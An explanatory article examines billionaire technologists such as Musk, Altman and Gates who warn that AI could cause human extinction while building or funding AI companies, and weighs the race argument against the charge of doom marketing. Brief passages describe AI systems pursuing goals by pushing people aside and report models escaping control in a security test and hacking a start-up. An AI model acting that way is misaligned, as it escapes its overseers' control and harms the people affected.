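# Billionaire technologists who warn of AI catastrophe while building AI companies

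## Who warned, what they said and what they built

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates are among a small group of very rich technologists who have publicly warned that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity and have also founded, run or financed companies that make it. Musk heads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, which since February 2026 has included xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which he and Musk founded with several others in 2015. Gates co-founded Microsoft, which has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI since 2019. Others with a similar record include Dario Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

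The press noticed how odd it was for people to sell a product they thought might kill everyone. When hundreds of researchers and executives signed a warning about extinction in May 2023, IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) compared the list to a who's who of the people developing the technology. Musk has come close to making the same point against himself. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), he reflected on having helped to create OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders then left to start a competitor. "My actions have really accelerated AI," he said, adding that he had not meant them to.

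Whether building AI companies really contradicts these men's warnings depends on what each thought would happen if he stayed out of the field, and on what he did after he entered it. The accuracy of their forecasts is a separate question, since a forecast can be right or wrong whether or not the person making it is sincere.

### What they say they are afraid of

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person or institution. The Independent's *What is superintelligence?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread worry about such AI, describing it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains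 of ...". AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm that nobody intended.

Altman (2015) gives one of the plainer accounts of the basic reason for fearing a loss of control, which is that an AI system could harm people without malice, in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post written before OpenAI existed. Developers usually give a program something to optimize, which Altman calls a "fitness function", and programs often reach their targets by routes that the programmer did not foresee. For most targets, it helps to have resources that people are currently using and to stay in operation. So a system far more capable than people might push them aside while pursuing its target, without caring about them either way. Altman compares this to washing one's hands, which people do because they don't want bacteria in the way, not because they bear them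 ill will.

Altman also worried that self-improving software might seem to progress slowly for years and then become much more capable in a short time, leaving little chance to correct a mistake. He allowed that the change might also be so gradual that people would barely notice it. Musk told The Economist that if the gap in intelligence between AI and people grows larger than the gap between people and chimpanzees, it is hard to imagine the chimpanzees in charge.

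The argument assumes that nobody finds a reliable way to give such a system goals that people can live with. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Axios also listed dangers that don't depend on losing control of an AI, such as people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. The warnings below cover both kinds of danger, but Musk's and Altman's most famous warnings are about losing control.

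### Warnings and ventures, 2014–2026

| Date | Who | Warning | Venture, gift or office |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2014 | Musk | – | Owns a stake in DeepMind, a London AI company, before Google buys it |
| October 2014 | Musk | Likens work on AI to "summoning the demon" | Runs Tesla and SpaceX |
| January 2015 | Musk | Endorses researchers' call for work on AI safety | Gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute |
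| January 2015 | Gates | Places himself among those "concerned about superintelligence" | Sits on Microsoft's board, which he leaves in 2020 |
| February 2015 | Altman | Calls superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | Runs Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups |
| December 2015 | Musk and Altman | – | Launch OpenAI as a nonprofit and co-chair it |
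| 2016 | Musk | – | Co-founds Neuralink, which makes implants that connect brains to computers |
| February 2018 | Musk | – | Leaves OpenAI's board |
| March 2023 | Musk | Signs the pause letter | Registers xAI the same month and announces it in July |
| May 2023 | Altman and Gates | Sign the extinction statement | OpenAI has released GPT-4 two months earlier |
| 2025 | Musk | Gives a 10 to 20% chance that robots wipe out humanity | Runs xAI |
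| February 2026 | Musk | – | Merges xAI into SpaceX |
| July 2026 | Musk | Calls the risk "not zero" and proposes to "enjoy the ride" | Has taken SpaceX public the month before |
| December 2026 | Musk | Tells *Tablet* magazine that a superintelligence might kill everyone, or nearly everyone | Heads SpaceX, with xAI inside it |

Musk delivered his best-known line at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014. Three months later he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015) covered both the line and the gift. Musk presented the money as support for specialists who had already raised the alarm. "I agree with them", he said of the AI researchers who had signed an open letter on the subject, according to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates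 $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). The Cambridge research centre CSER (2015), which Musk advised, reported that most of the grants would pay for technical research on AI and the rest for work in economics, law, ethics and policy. The gift was a real contribution to a field that had very little money at the time. OpenAI launched eleven months later, in December 2015, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence*. Musk has explained OpenAI as an attempt to counter Google.

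Musk has never withdrawn his warnings, but they have changed. In the mid-2010s he called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat", a phrase quoted in *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for general readers. In 2023 he signed a demand for a pause. By his July 2026 interview with The Economist, he doubted that anyone should press a stop button even if one existed, because the most likely outcome was "incredible abundance for all". When the interviewer asked whether he stood by the 10 to 20% he had given on Senator Ted Cruz's podcast the year before, Musk answered with a remark about the heat death of the universe. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) noted that he recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped control in a security test and hacked a start-up.

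The latest entry in the table comes from the first episode of *God Coded*, a podcast that *Tablet* released on December 1, 2026. Most of the conversation was about religion and consciousness, which was also the focus of The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says there is a 'good chance' humans are created* (2026). But Musk also named natural disaster, nuclear war and a superintelligence that goes wrong and kills all or nearly all people as things that could end the present high point of civilization, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti's *Человечество может оказаться под угрозой из-за развития ИИ, заявил Маск* (2026). He again put the chance of the AI outcome at more than zero, a weak claim that fits an estimate of one in ten thousand as well as one of 20%. In late 2026, Musk was still saying publicly that AI could kill everyone, but in these two interviews he neither gave a number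 nor asked anyone to stop.

Altman's early warnings were, if anything, blunter. The post of February 2015 opens with the sentence about the greatest threat, and a little further on he asks how humanity can survive the arrival of such machines and answers that it may not be possible. That June, while he was helping to found OpenAI, he predicted in public that AI would probably finish the world off, and that "there'll be great companies" before it did. The journalist Garrison Lovely collected both remarks in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a survey of executives' statements that he published in his newsletter in December 2024. The June line was plainly half a joke. The blog post was not, and it is hard to see what he stood to sell by it, since he had no AI company of his own yet. (Altman's tone has since become much more reassuring.)

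There is less on record from Gates. In January 2015, answering questions from the public on Reddit, he said that he was "in the camp that is concerned about superintelligence" and did not understand why some people were not concerned. He expected the trouble to come some decades after machines began taking over ordinary jobs. The rest of the record is mainly his signature on the 2023 statement. He has invested in AI but has never run a company whose main business was AI, so he belongs in this group more as an investor than as a builder.

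### The two open letters of 2023

Two documents, published about two months apart, brought these scattered remarks to public attention. People often confuse them, but their requests and signers differed.

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk had given $10 million. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, released that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories would not agree to one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, and legal liability for harm that AI causes. It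 did not call for a halt to AI development in general.

Kahn (2023), writing in *Fortune* as the letter became public, counted more than 1,100 signatories, among them Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI made image-generating software. The total later passed 31,000. Altman and Gates did not sign. Musk leads technology companies himself, yet the letter he signed said that decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilization "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Asked about the letter in 2026, Musk played it down, telling The Economist that his was one of some 500 signatures.

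On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, followed with a one-sentence statement on extinction. Its signers declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and set that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) contrasted the statement's brevity with the earlier call for a moratorium. The center kept it short deliberately, explaining in *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that it wanted to show how many experts and public figures took them seriously. Because the statement proposed no policy, people who would never have agreed on one could still sign it.

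Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named as signatories of the statement Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of the three leading laboratories, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world. Gates also signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and Mostaque, who signed both documents. The center noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. Pixel Envy's *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a ‘Risk of Extinction’* noted that Musk had not signed either. Two co-founders of his company xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, did sign.

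Musk signed the letter calling for a pause, while Altman and Gates signed the statement, which made no demands. Altman's choice matched his stated position. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published the same month, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping the technology would require something like a worldwide surveillance regime and might fail even then. Neither signature required much of its signer. Musk had no model in training that a pause would have interrupted, and Altman's signature did not commit OpenAI to any particular action. The signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what the two men believed than they seem, and the remarks of 2014 and 2015 are probably better evidence.

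### How each man's wealth depends on AI

Musk was rich from cars and rockets long before he owned a language model, but SpaceX investors are now partly buying AI. SpaceX's public offering in June 2026 made him the first trillionaire, CBS News reported in *Elon Musk becomes the world's first trillionaire with SpaceX's IPO*. His fortune then fell with the share price but recovered, and Bloomberg put it at $1.04 trillion on October 5, according to The Straits Times' *Musk is a trillionaire again as SpaceX claws back post-IPO slump* (2026). The article also reported that Morgan Stanley was recommending the stock as a cheap way to invest in both space and AI. When The Economist's interviewer told Musk that, according to the prospectus, AI would bring in the overwhelming majority of SpaceX's revenue, he did not dispute it. He replied that the economy would come down to digital and physical intelligence,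 and said a little later that money would not matter in 2036.

Altman's case is stranger because he holds no shares in OpenAI. He explained this again to *Vanity Fair* in October 2026 and said that the share price would come second to the company's mission, according to Dina's *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (2026). By contrast, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, entered the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans in September at $25.5 billion. The comparison in The Business Index's *Greg Brockman Is Now Worth Eight Times More Than Sam Altman* (2026) implies that Altman has a little over $3 billion.

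Altman's lack of shares in OpenAI counts against the simplest suspicion, that he talks up AI to raise the value of his own stake. But he still has personal interests at stake. He owns a large portfolio of other companies, and when OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering, Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected regulators and investors to look closely at where those holdings overlap with OpenAI's dealings. Running OpenAI also gives him influence, which rich lists don't measure. In September 2026 he put the offering on hold, citing AI safety, as Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*.

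Gates made his fortune at Microsoft decades before the current boom and has held no formal position there since 2020. Anthropic's seven co-founders are among the warners who most clearly became rich through AI itself. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported that each holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $14 billion in October 2026, and that they have promised to give most of it away. He wrote that the company's public offering could double the value of each stake.

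### The executives who gave no such warning

Lovely's survey in Obsolete is the best evidence that technology executives do not routinely predict the end of the world. He reviewed the public statements of the people who ran the most valuable technology companies in late 2024 and found that only Musk had explicitly said that AI poses an existential risk.

When asked in 2016 whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose "more hysterical". By April 2024 he was more careful, saying only that nothing Meta or others would be working on in the next year came close to that kind of danger. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and said in 2023 that AI tools were much more likely to save people than to destroy them. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers use, told *The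 New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was no different from a microwave oven: "I know how it works, so there's nothing there." Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast".

Some of the answers are harder to classify. Sundar Pichai of Google told *60 Minutes* in April 2023 that the downside of AI was that, at some point, "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing", close to what Altman had written in 2015. Nadella's remark is about whether AGI will arrive, not whether it would be safe, and a reader of Lovely's article pointed to a February 2023 interview in which Nadella called runaway AI "a real problem" if it ever happened. The survey is two years old and covers only what these people chose to say in public.

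Lovely argues from this pattern that if talk of extinction helped the technology industry, more of its leaders would talk that way. He cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which describes a 2014 meeting to which Zuckerberg invited Musk. Zuckerberg brought several Facebook researchers for support and tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. So at least one very large company saw the warnings as a threat to its business.

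The warnings came from only some AI companies, which counts strongly against an industry-wide plot but less strongly against the narrower suspicion that executives warned of danger to attract investors. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind said that extremely powerful AI might be lethal. OpenAI and Anthropic had little to offer investors except the prospect of such AI, whereas Meta, Amazon and Microsoft could live on advertising, shops and software. Sincere belief would produce the same pattern, since the people most likely to start a company devoted to AGI are those who already think AGI will matter more than anything else, for good or ill. Executives' statements alone cannot show which explanation is right.

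There are three competing explanations for why these technologists warn about AI while building it. The first is that building it is a responsible answer to the danger, because someone will build it anyway and it should be someone careful. The second is that the warnings help their businesses, by making their products sound powerful or by inviting rules that burden competitors more. The third is that their fear is real, but they also want to be the ones in control.

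## The argument for building what one fears

The race argument says that careful people should build AI because someone will build it anyway. It has four premises, most of which its proponents have stated explicitly.

1. AGI will come whether or not any one person works on it. "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI," Musk said in July 2026, as The News International reported.
2. Whoever builds it first will shape the outcome. Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, the 2015 sequel to his post on why people should fear superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), wrote that "what happens with the first SMI to be developed will be very important".
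3. Some of the people who could get there first are careless. Altman wrote in general terms of "bad guys" whom regulation should slow down. Musk had a particular man in mind, Google's co-founder Larry Page.
4. A careful builder can lower the risk, but only from the front of the field. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough.

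If all four are true, staying out prevents nothing and leaves the outcome to worse people. The argument doesn't require optimism about AI. When The Economist's editor asked Musk whether he would board a rocket with a 10 to 20% chance of blowing up, he said he would, and that all anyone can do is make the bad outcome less likely, according to a Chinese account of the interview, Wallstreetcn's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). The comparison leaves out the other eight billion people who would bear the risk from AI without being asked. Someone who thinks like this can found an AI company in good conscience as long as the risk would have been higher without him, which is hard to show.

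### Page, Google and the founding of OpenAI

Musk traces OpenAI to a quarrel with Page. Testifying in April 2026 in his lawsuit against the company, he recalled asking Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about AI. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes Musk as saying that OpenAI exists because of that insult. Fortune (2026) reported that he also described *Terminator* to the jury as the bad outcome of AI and *Star Trek* as the good one.

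This is one side's account of a private conversation, and Musk had a legal interest in making OpenAI's origins sound high-minded. But he did not make the story up for the trial. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described Page and Musk having much the same argument at a party, including the word "speciesist."

Page's opinions worried Musk because Page ran Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent in AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also described evidence, filed before the trial, that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to develop AI more safely than the profit-driven companies run by Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin, and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. Musk then recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google, and he says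 Page never spoke to him again.

Altman reached the same conclusion by different reasoning. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he granted that if machines replaced humans, this might in some sense be evolution "working as designed", but he thought people should fight it, which is roughly the opposite of the view Musk attributes to Page. In part 2 he proposed regulation by a new government agency. He wanted governments to look out for groups training superhuman systems, and companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network and get human approval for each round of a program's self-improvement. Altman was "not very optimistic" that such safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors. He also doubted that a little regulation would make American companies lose their lead, which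 he thought was huge.

Altman did not propose starting a laboratory in either post, but within months he had moved from calling for regulation to proposing that AI be built. In a private email to Musk that May, he suggested that if AI was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The people he thanked for reading drafts of the posts included Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic, whom he singled out with the words "especially Dario".

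OpenAI's founders announced the organization on December 11, 2015. Their announcement, reprinted in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), gives the goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) welcomed the venture as a practical effort on a problem that had so far produced mostly hand-wringing.

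In its charter, published just over two years later, OpenAI addressed the obvious danger of its own strategy, that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise follows from the race argument, under which there is no reason to race against a builder who is just as careful. But OpenAI itself judges who counts as careful, and it has never announced that it was standing down for a competitor.

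### How a careful builder is supposed to help

A company run by worried people makes AI safer only if it does something differently, and the founders have had quite different ideas about what that should be.

OpenAI's original answer was openness and nonprofit status. Publishing research and spreading the technology widely is a sensible response to the danger that one company ends up with all the power. It is a much worse response to the danger that nobody can control the technology, since careless builders can read published research too. OpenAI had partly accepted this by 2018, when it wrote in its charter that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less. Nonprofit status was meant to remove the financial pressure to rush out products. Musk testified that he could have made OpenAI a for-profit company from the start and decided against it, according to Quartz (2026),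 though he had been willing to accept a small for-profit subsidiary.

Neither founder kept to the nonprofit idea. Altman told the court that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only with a for-profit structure, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk testified that AI would be safe only if people seeking to profit from it were kept away, but later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its 2024 tax filing, after including it in every earlier one, Fortune (2026) found. If Altman is right about the money, as he may well be, a careful builder could not both reach the front of the field and keep the nonprofit structure that was supposed to keep it careful.

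Musk's answer at xAI is a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. He explained his reasoning in an October 2026 interview with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, which the Chinese site Huxiu published in edited form as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). He argued that an AI with a deep curiosity about the universe would consider human civilization worth studying and so would want to preserve it. He also said that an AI might go mad if its makers forced it to accept contradictory statements as true. His example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to take the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and tries to satisfy both orders by killing the crew and delivering their bodies.

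The point about contradictory orders is reasonable, but the claim about curiosity is much weaker. Scientists are curious about mice and still harm them in experiments. An AI could likewise know everything about people and not care about their welfare, which is the indifference Altman worried about in 2015. In the interview, Musk himself compares people to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, observed from a distance by the superintelligence, which is presumably less than most people would want from a safety plan.

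Neuralink is based on a different idea, that people could keep up with AI by merging with it. Musk has argued since about 2016 that a fast enough connection between brain and computer would let people share in the abilities of advanced AI instead of being left behind as its pets. Altman also called "the human/machine merge" the most optimistic long-term prospect in part 2, and in a 2017 post, quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he wrote that humans would be the first species "to design our own descendants". Truthdig objects that this outcome would also mean the end of humanity as it now exists. Neuralink's first implants let paralyzed people control a computer, but a merger would have to arrive before superintelligence to protect anyone from it. A person could also develop brain implants without building a frontier AI model, so the idea supports Neuralink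 much more than it supports xAI.

Amodei's argument for Anthropic is probably the most defensible, because Anthropic doesn't have to win for it to work. It has two parts. Researchers can study the most dangerous behavior only in the most capable models, so safety research needs a company that has them. OpenAI has made the same claim, writing in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. The other part is that a leading company can set standards which competitors and governments then copy. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". There is some evidence for it. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within the following year. (The British government was also asking the companies for such policies at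 the time, so Anthropic can't take all the credit.)

Musk similarly told The Economist that leading companies should get a week or two to test each other's models before release, because a competitor has every reason to be honest about the faults it finds (reported in The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026). Only someone with a leading laboratory could take part in such testing.

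### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose one company is on course to build AGI, and that if it does so alone there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. A more careful company is considering whether to compete. If it does, it has a 40% chance of building AGI first, and its AGI would carry only a 10% risk of catastrophe. The original company would still be first the other 60% of the time.

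If the newcomer's arrival changes nothing else, the total risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%. This is four percentage points lower than it would be without the newcomer, so the race argument holds.

But a company with a competitor may test less and release sooner. If its risk becomes *r*, entry still helps only when 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × *r* is below 20%, so *r* must stay below about 26.7%. The newcomer may hurry too. If its risk rises from 10% to 15%, the limit on *r* falls to about 23.3%.

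| Situation | Newcomer's risk | Original company's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | – | 20% | 20% |
| Newcomer enters, nobody hurries | 10% | 20% | 16% |
| Only the original company hurries | 10% | 25% | 19% |
| Both hurry | 15% | 25% | 21% |

In the last row, a company that is much more careful than its competitor still makes the world less safe by entering. Its founders would have been wrong to build their AGI, even though they could truthfully tell themselves it would be the safer one.

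In general, the most extra risk a newcomer can cause in its competitor without raising the overall risk equals the newcomer's odds of winning multiplied by the safety gap between the two companies. Here the odds are 40 to 60, or two thirds, and the gap is ten points, so the limit is about 6.7 points. If the newcomer's own hurry halves the gap, the limit also halves. The limit is close to zero for a company that is far behind or only slightly more careful than the leader.

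The arithmetic leaves out two important effects. Amodei hopes that a careful competitor will make the others more careful, so that *r* falls below 20%, in which case entry would help even if the newcomer never wins. But a newcomer may also inspire more companies to enter, and the example includes only two.

### What happened after they entered

In 2015 OpenAI's founders were worried mainly about Google. By 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all competing with Google and with each other. Fan and Nguyen observe in a law review article on how the companies govern themselves that concern about safety shaped the corporate structures of all three newcomers, yet the three are racing to build the same kind of model. Each was partly a reaction to an earlier company. Musk says that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they had lost trust in Altman, and he started xAI after his own break with OpenAI.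 Companies founded out of concern about safety have thus added to the number of competitors. The reasoning that led to OpenAI also led to Anthropic and xAI, and anyone who distrusts the current leaders can use it to justify starting another company.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres takes this argument much further in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Torres argues that nobody has done more to speed up the race than the people who warned about it, and compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be made captain. Much of the evidence is financial. Peter Thiel invested $1.85 million in DeepMind after its co-founder Demis Hassabis approached him around the time of a 2010 conference. Thiel had helped found the conference with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is now among the most alarmed of those warning about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who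 calls AI by far the biggest risk of the century, invested early in DeepMind and later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic.

It is hard to deny that they brought the race forward, and Musk doesn't deny it. Google had kept its chatbots from the public until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and then announced one within about ten weeks. This is the danger in the worked example, where a competitor hurries because someone else has entered. Torres thinks there might have been no race without them, but that goes too far, since Google and Facebook had good commercial reasons to invest heavily in AI once it began to work.

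DeepMind and OpenAI also seem to have differed less on safety than OpenAI's founders supposed. Salon notes that Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011. Page may have been as careless as Musk says, but the people doing the work for him shared Musk's fear.

The premise that AGI is coming anyway also has problems. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023, which would have made little sense if he believed a pause was impossible. The machine learning researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the heads of AI companies are frightened and would like someone to stop the race, but wrongly assume that nobody can. Training needs enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and he argued that if governments kept both from everyone, the race could not continue at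 anything like its current pace. It is uncertain whether governments would agree to this, but a company can also choose its own speed. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman made that commitment to the council in September 2026.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, considers the race itself a danger. He has argued for years that competition pushes companies to go ahead before they know how to keep their systems under control, and this argument led to his role as a witness in Musk's lawsuit. If he is right, the risk from even a careful company rises with the competitive pressure on it, and its founders add to that pressure by entering the race.

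The race argument holds only if the new companies made AI development safer on balance, and there is better evidence that they made it faster. Nobody can rerun the last eleven years without OpenAI, so it remains possible that Google, left alone, would have built something dangerous in secret, and that the public attention and safety research that came with the newcomers were worth the extra speed.

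### Musk's remark to the staff of Cursor

In August 2026 Musk reportedly gave a version of the argument that seems to defeat itself. He was addressing the staff of Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, for the first time, just after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company. According to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, which drew on five unnamed insiders, he told them that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing. Citing the same report, Pearl (2026) wrote in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* that Musk also said AI models were sure to become too advanced for humanity to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build the technology before other companies did.

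Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asked why it matters who builds AI first if it will escape control no matter what. He added that Musk had not claimed, as competitors such as Anthropic do, that his company could be trusted to build it safely. In the terms of the worked example, if losing control is the catastrophe and it happens whoever wins, there is no safety gap between the companies. A newcomer then adds to the hurry without any safety benefit to offset it.

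The remark reached the public third-hand and in paraphrase, so Musk may well have said more. He gave a better version at the trial in April, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, when he compared AI to a very smart child whom parents can't control once it has grown up but can teach to be honest and good. On this view, people will lose control of AI in any case, but what happens afterwards depends on the values its builder gave it. That removes the contradiction, because losing control of a kind superintelligence might not be a catastrophe.

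It also demands much more of the builder. A company that expects to keep control can correct its mistakes later, whereas a company that expects to lose control has to get the values right before that happens and make them last. Nobody yet knows how to do this, and xAI's practice gives little reason to think it is closer than its competitors. Its position in the race weakens its case further. If a company has only a 10% chance of winning, then even with the ten-point safety gap of the example, joining the race lowers the overall risk only if it adds less than about 1.1 points to its competitors' risk. Musk praised Anthropic at the same meeting, and a month earlier he had called Amodei a principled person who really worries about where AI is going. If such a person runs the leading company, the race argument gives Musk more reason to help Anthropic than to try to overtake it.

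Someone defending this argument could also say that control will last for a while, and that whoever is first could use the time to hold everyone else back. This might make sense for a company that had a long lead and was prepared to stop. xAI doesn't have the lead, and the published accounts of the meeting don't mention stopping.

On a simpler reading, the remark isn't about safety at all. In July Musk said that one could be sad about the acceleration of AI "or join the club", and Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) summarized his position as there being no point in trying to slow superintelligence down. In October he told Isaacson both that taking part is more meaningful than watching and that it might let him steer. Only the second reason is a version of the race argument. The first would apply equally to someone who had no hope of making AI safer.

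## The charge that warnings serve the warner's business

Many critics think the race argument gives AI executives too much credit, and that executives talk about extinction because it is good for business. The charge usually combines four claims: warnings advertise a product's power, help a company raise money and hire staff, invite rules that burden smaller companies more than large ones, and draw attention away from harm AI is already doing.

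Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list all four among the ways talk of existential risk benefits technology companies. They also point out that academics and campaigners with nothing to sell can unintentionally serve the companies' interests by giving the same warnings. So a warning's benefit to the speaker doesn't establish why he gave it. Testing his motive requires a case where profit and sincere fear would lead him to act differently. Such cases are fairly rare, because a person who believes AI will be immensely powerful has reason both to fear it and to expect to make money from it.

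### Advertising the product's power

The advertising charge is roughly that warnings of catastrophe promote a company's software, because software that might end civilization can presumably also handle ordinary business tasks. Critics made this charge as soon as executives signed the extinction statement in 2023. Pixel Envy accepted that the researchers who signed were sincere but did not believe the executives, who were releasing new products as fast as they could.

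By 2026 the practice had a name, "doom marketing". Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that in June, days after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, it published a blog post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development. OpenAI, which had also filed, floated an international body that could slow development if necessary. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, an academic and longtime critic of AI hype, called the two companies' talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing". Marcus meant that they were trying to calm a public that had turned against AI. A company could be doing that, trying to impress customers, or both.

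The charge has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* set the companies' warnings beside their new models, free-usage promotions and share filings. Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in the same paper in which it disclosed that AI was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's own software. That figure would alarm a worried reader, but it might also attract investors.

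Most of the warnings are not about products on sale, which suggests that advertising is not their main purpose. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said in September 2026 that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about a future superintelligence, NDTV reported. If advertising were the main purpose, one would also expect warnings to become louder when a company has something to sell. That pattern fits the middle of 2026, but AI was improving very quickly then, which would have alarmed sincere people too. Altman's bleakest warnings do not fit the pattern, because he gave them before he had an AI company.

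The companies also have not always seemed to enjoy their reputation. In October 2024 Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go with AI, partly in response to being known as a "doomer", as Lovely noted in Obsolete. A chief executive who thought warnings of doom were selling his product would have had little reason to publish it. Advertising probably explains the timing and wording of some corporate documents, but it does not explain well why the people behind them started worrying.

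### Attracting investors and staff

Warnings can also attract people other than customers. Investors may conclude that whoever owns a technology that powerful will own most of the economy, and ambitious engineers may want to work on what they see as the most important problem in history.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) gives the most developed version of this argument in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Ordinary hype promises results soon, and investors lose interest when the results don't come. "Deep hype" makes promises so distant and vague that nobody can check them in the meantime. Warnings of extinction and promises of abundance both sustain this hype, because both assume that the technology will arrive and transform everything. The warnings also let executives and investors present a risky bet as an ethical duty and themselves as the right people to manage the danger. One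 of the paper's examples is Worldcoin, Altman's identity and payments venture, which offers to solve problems that AI such as OpenAI's would create.

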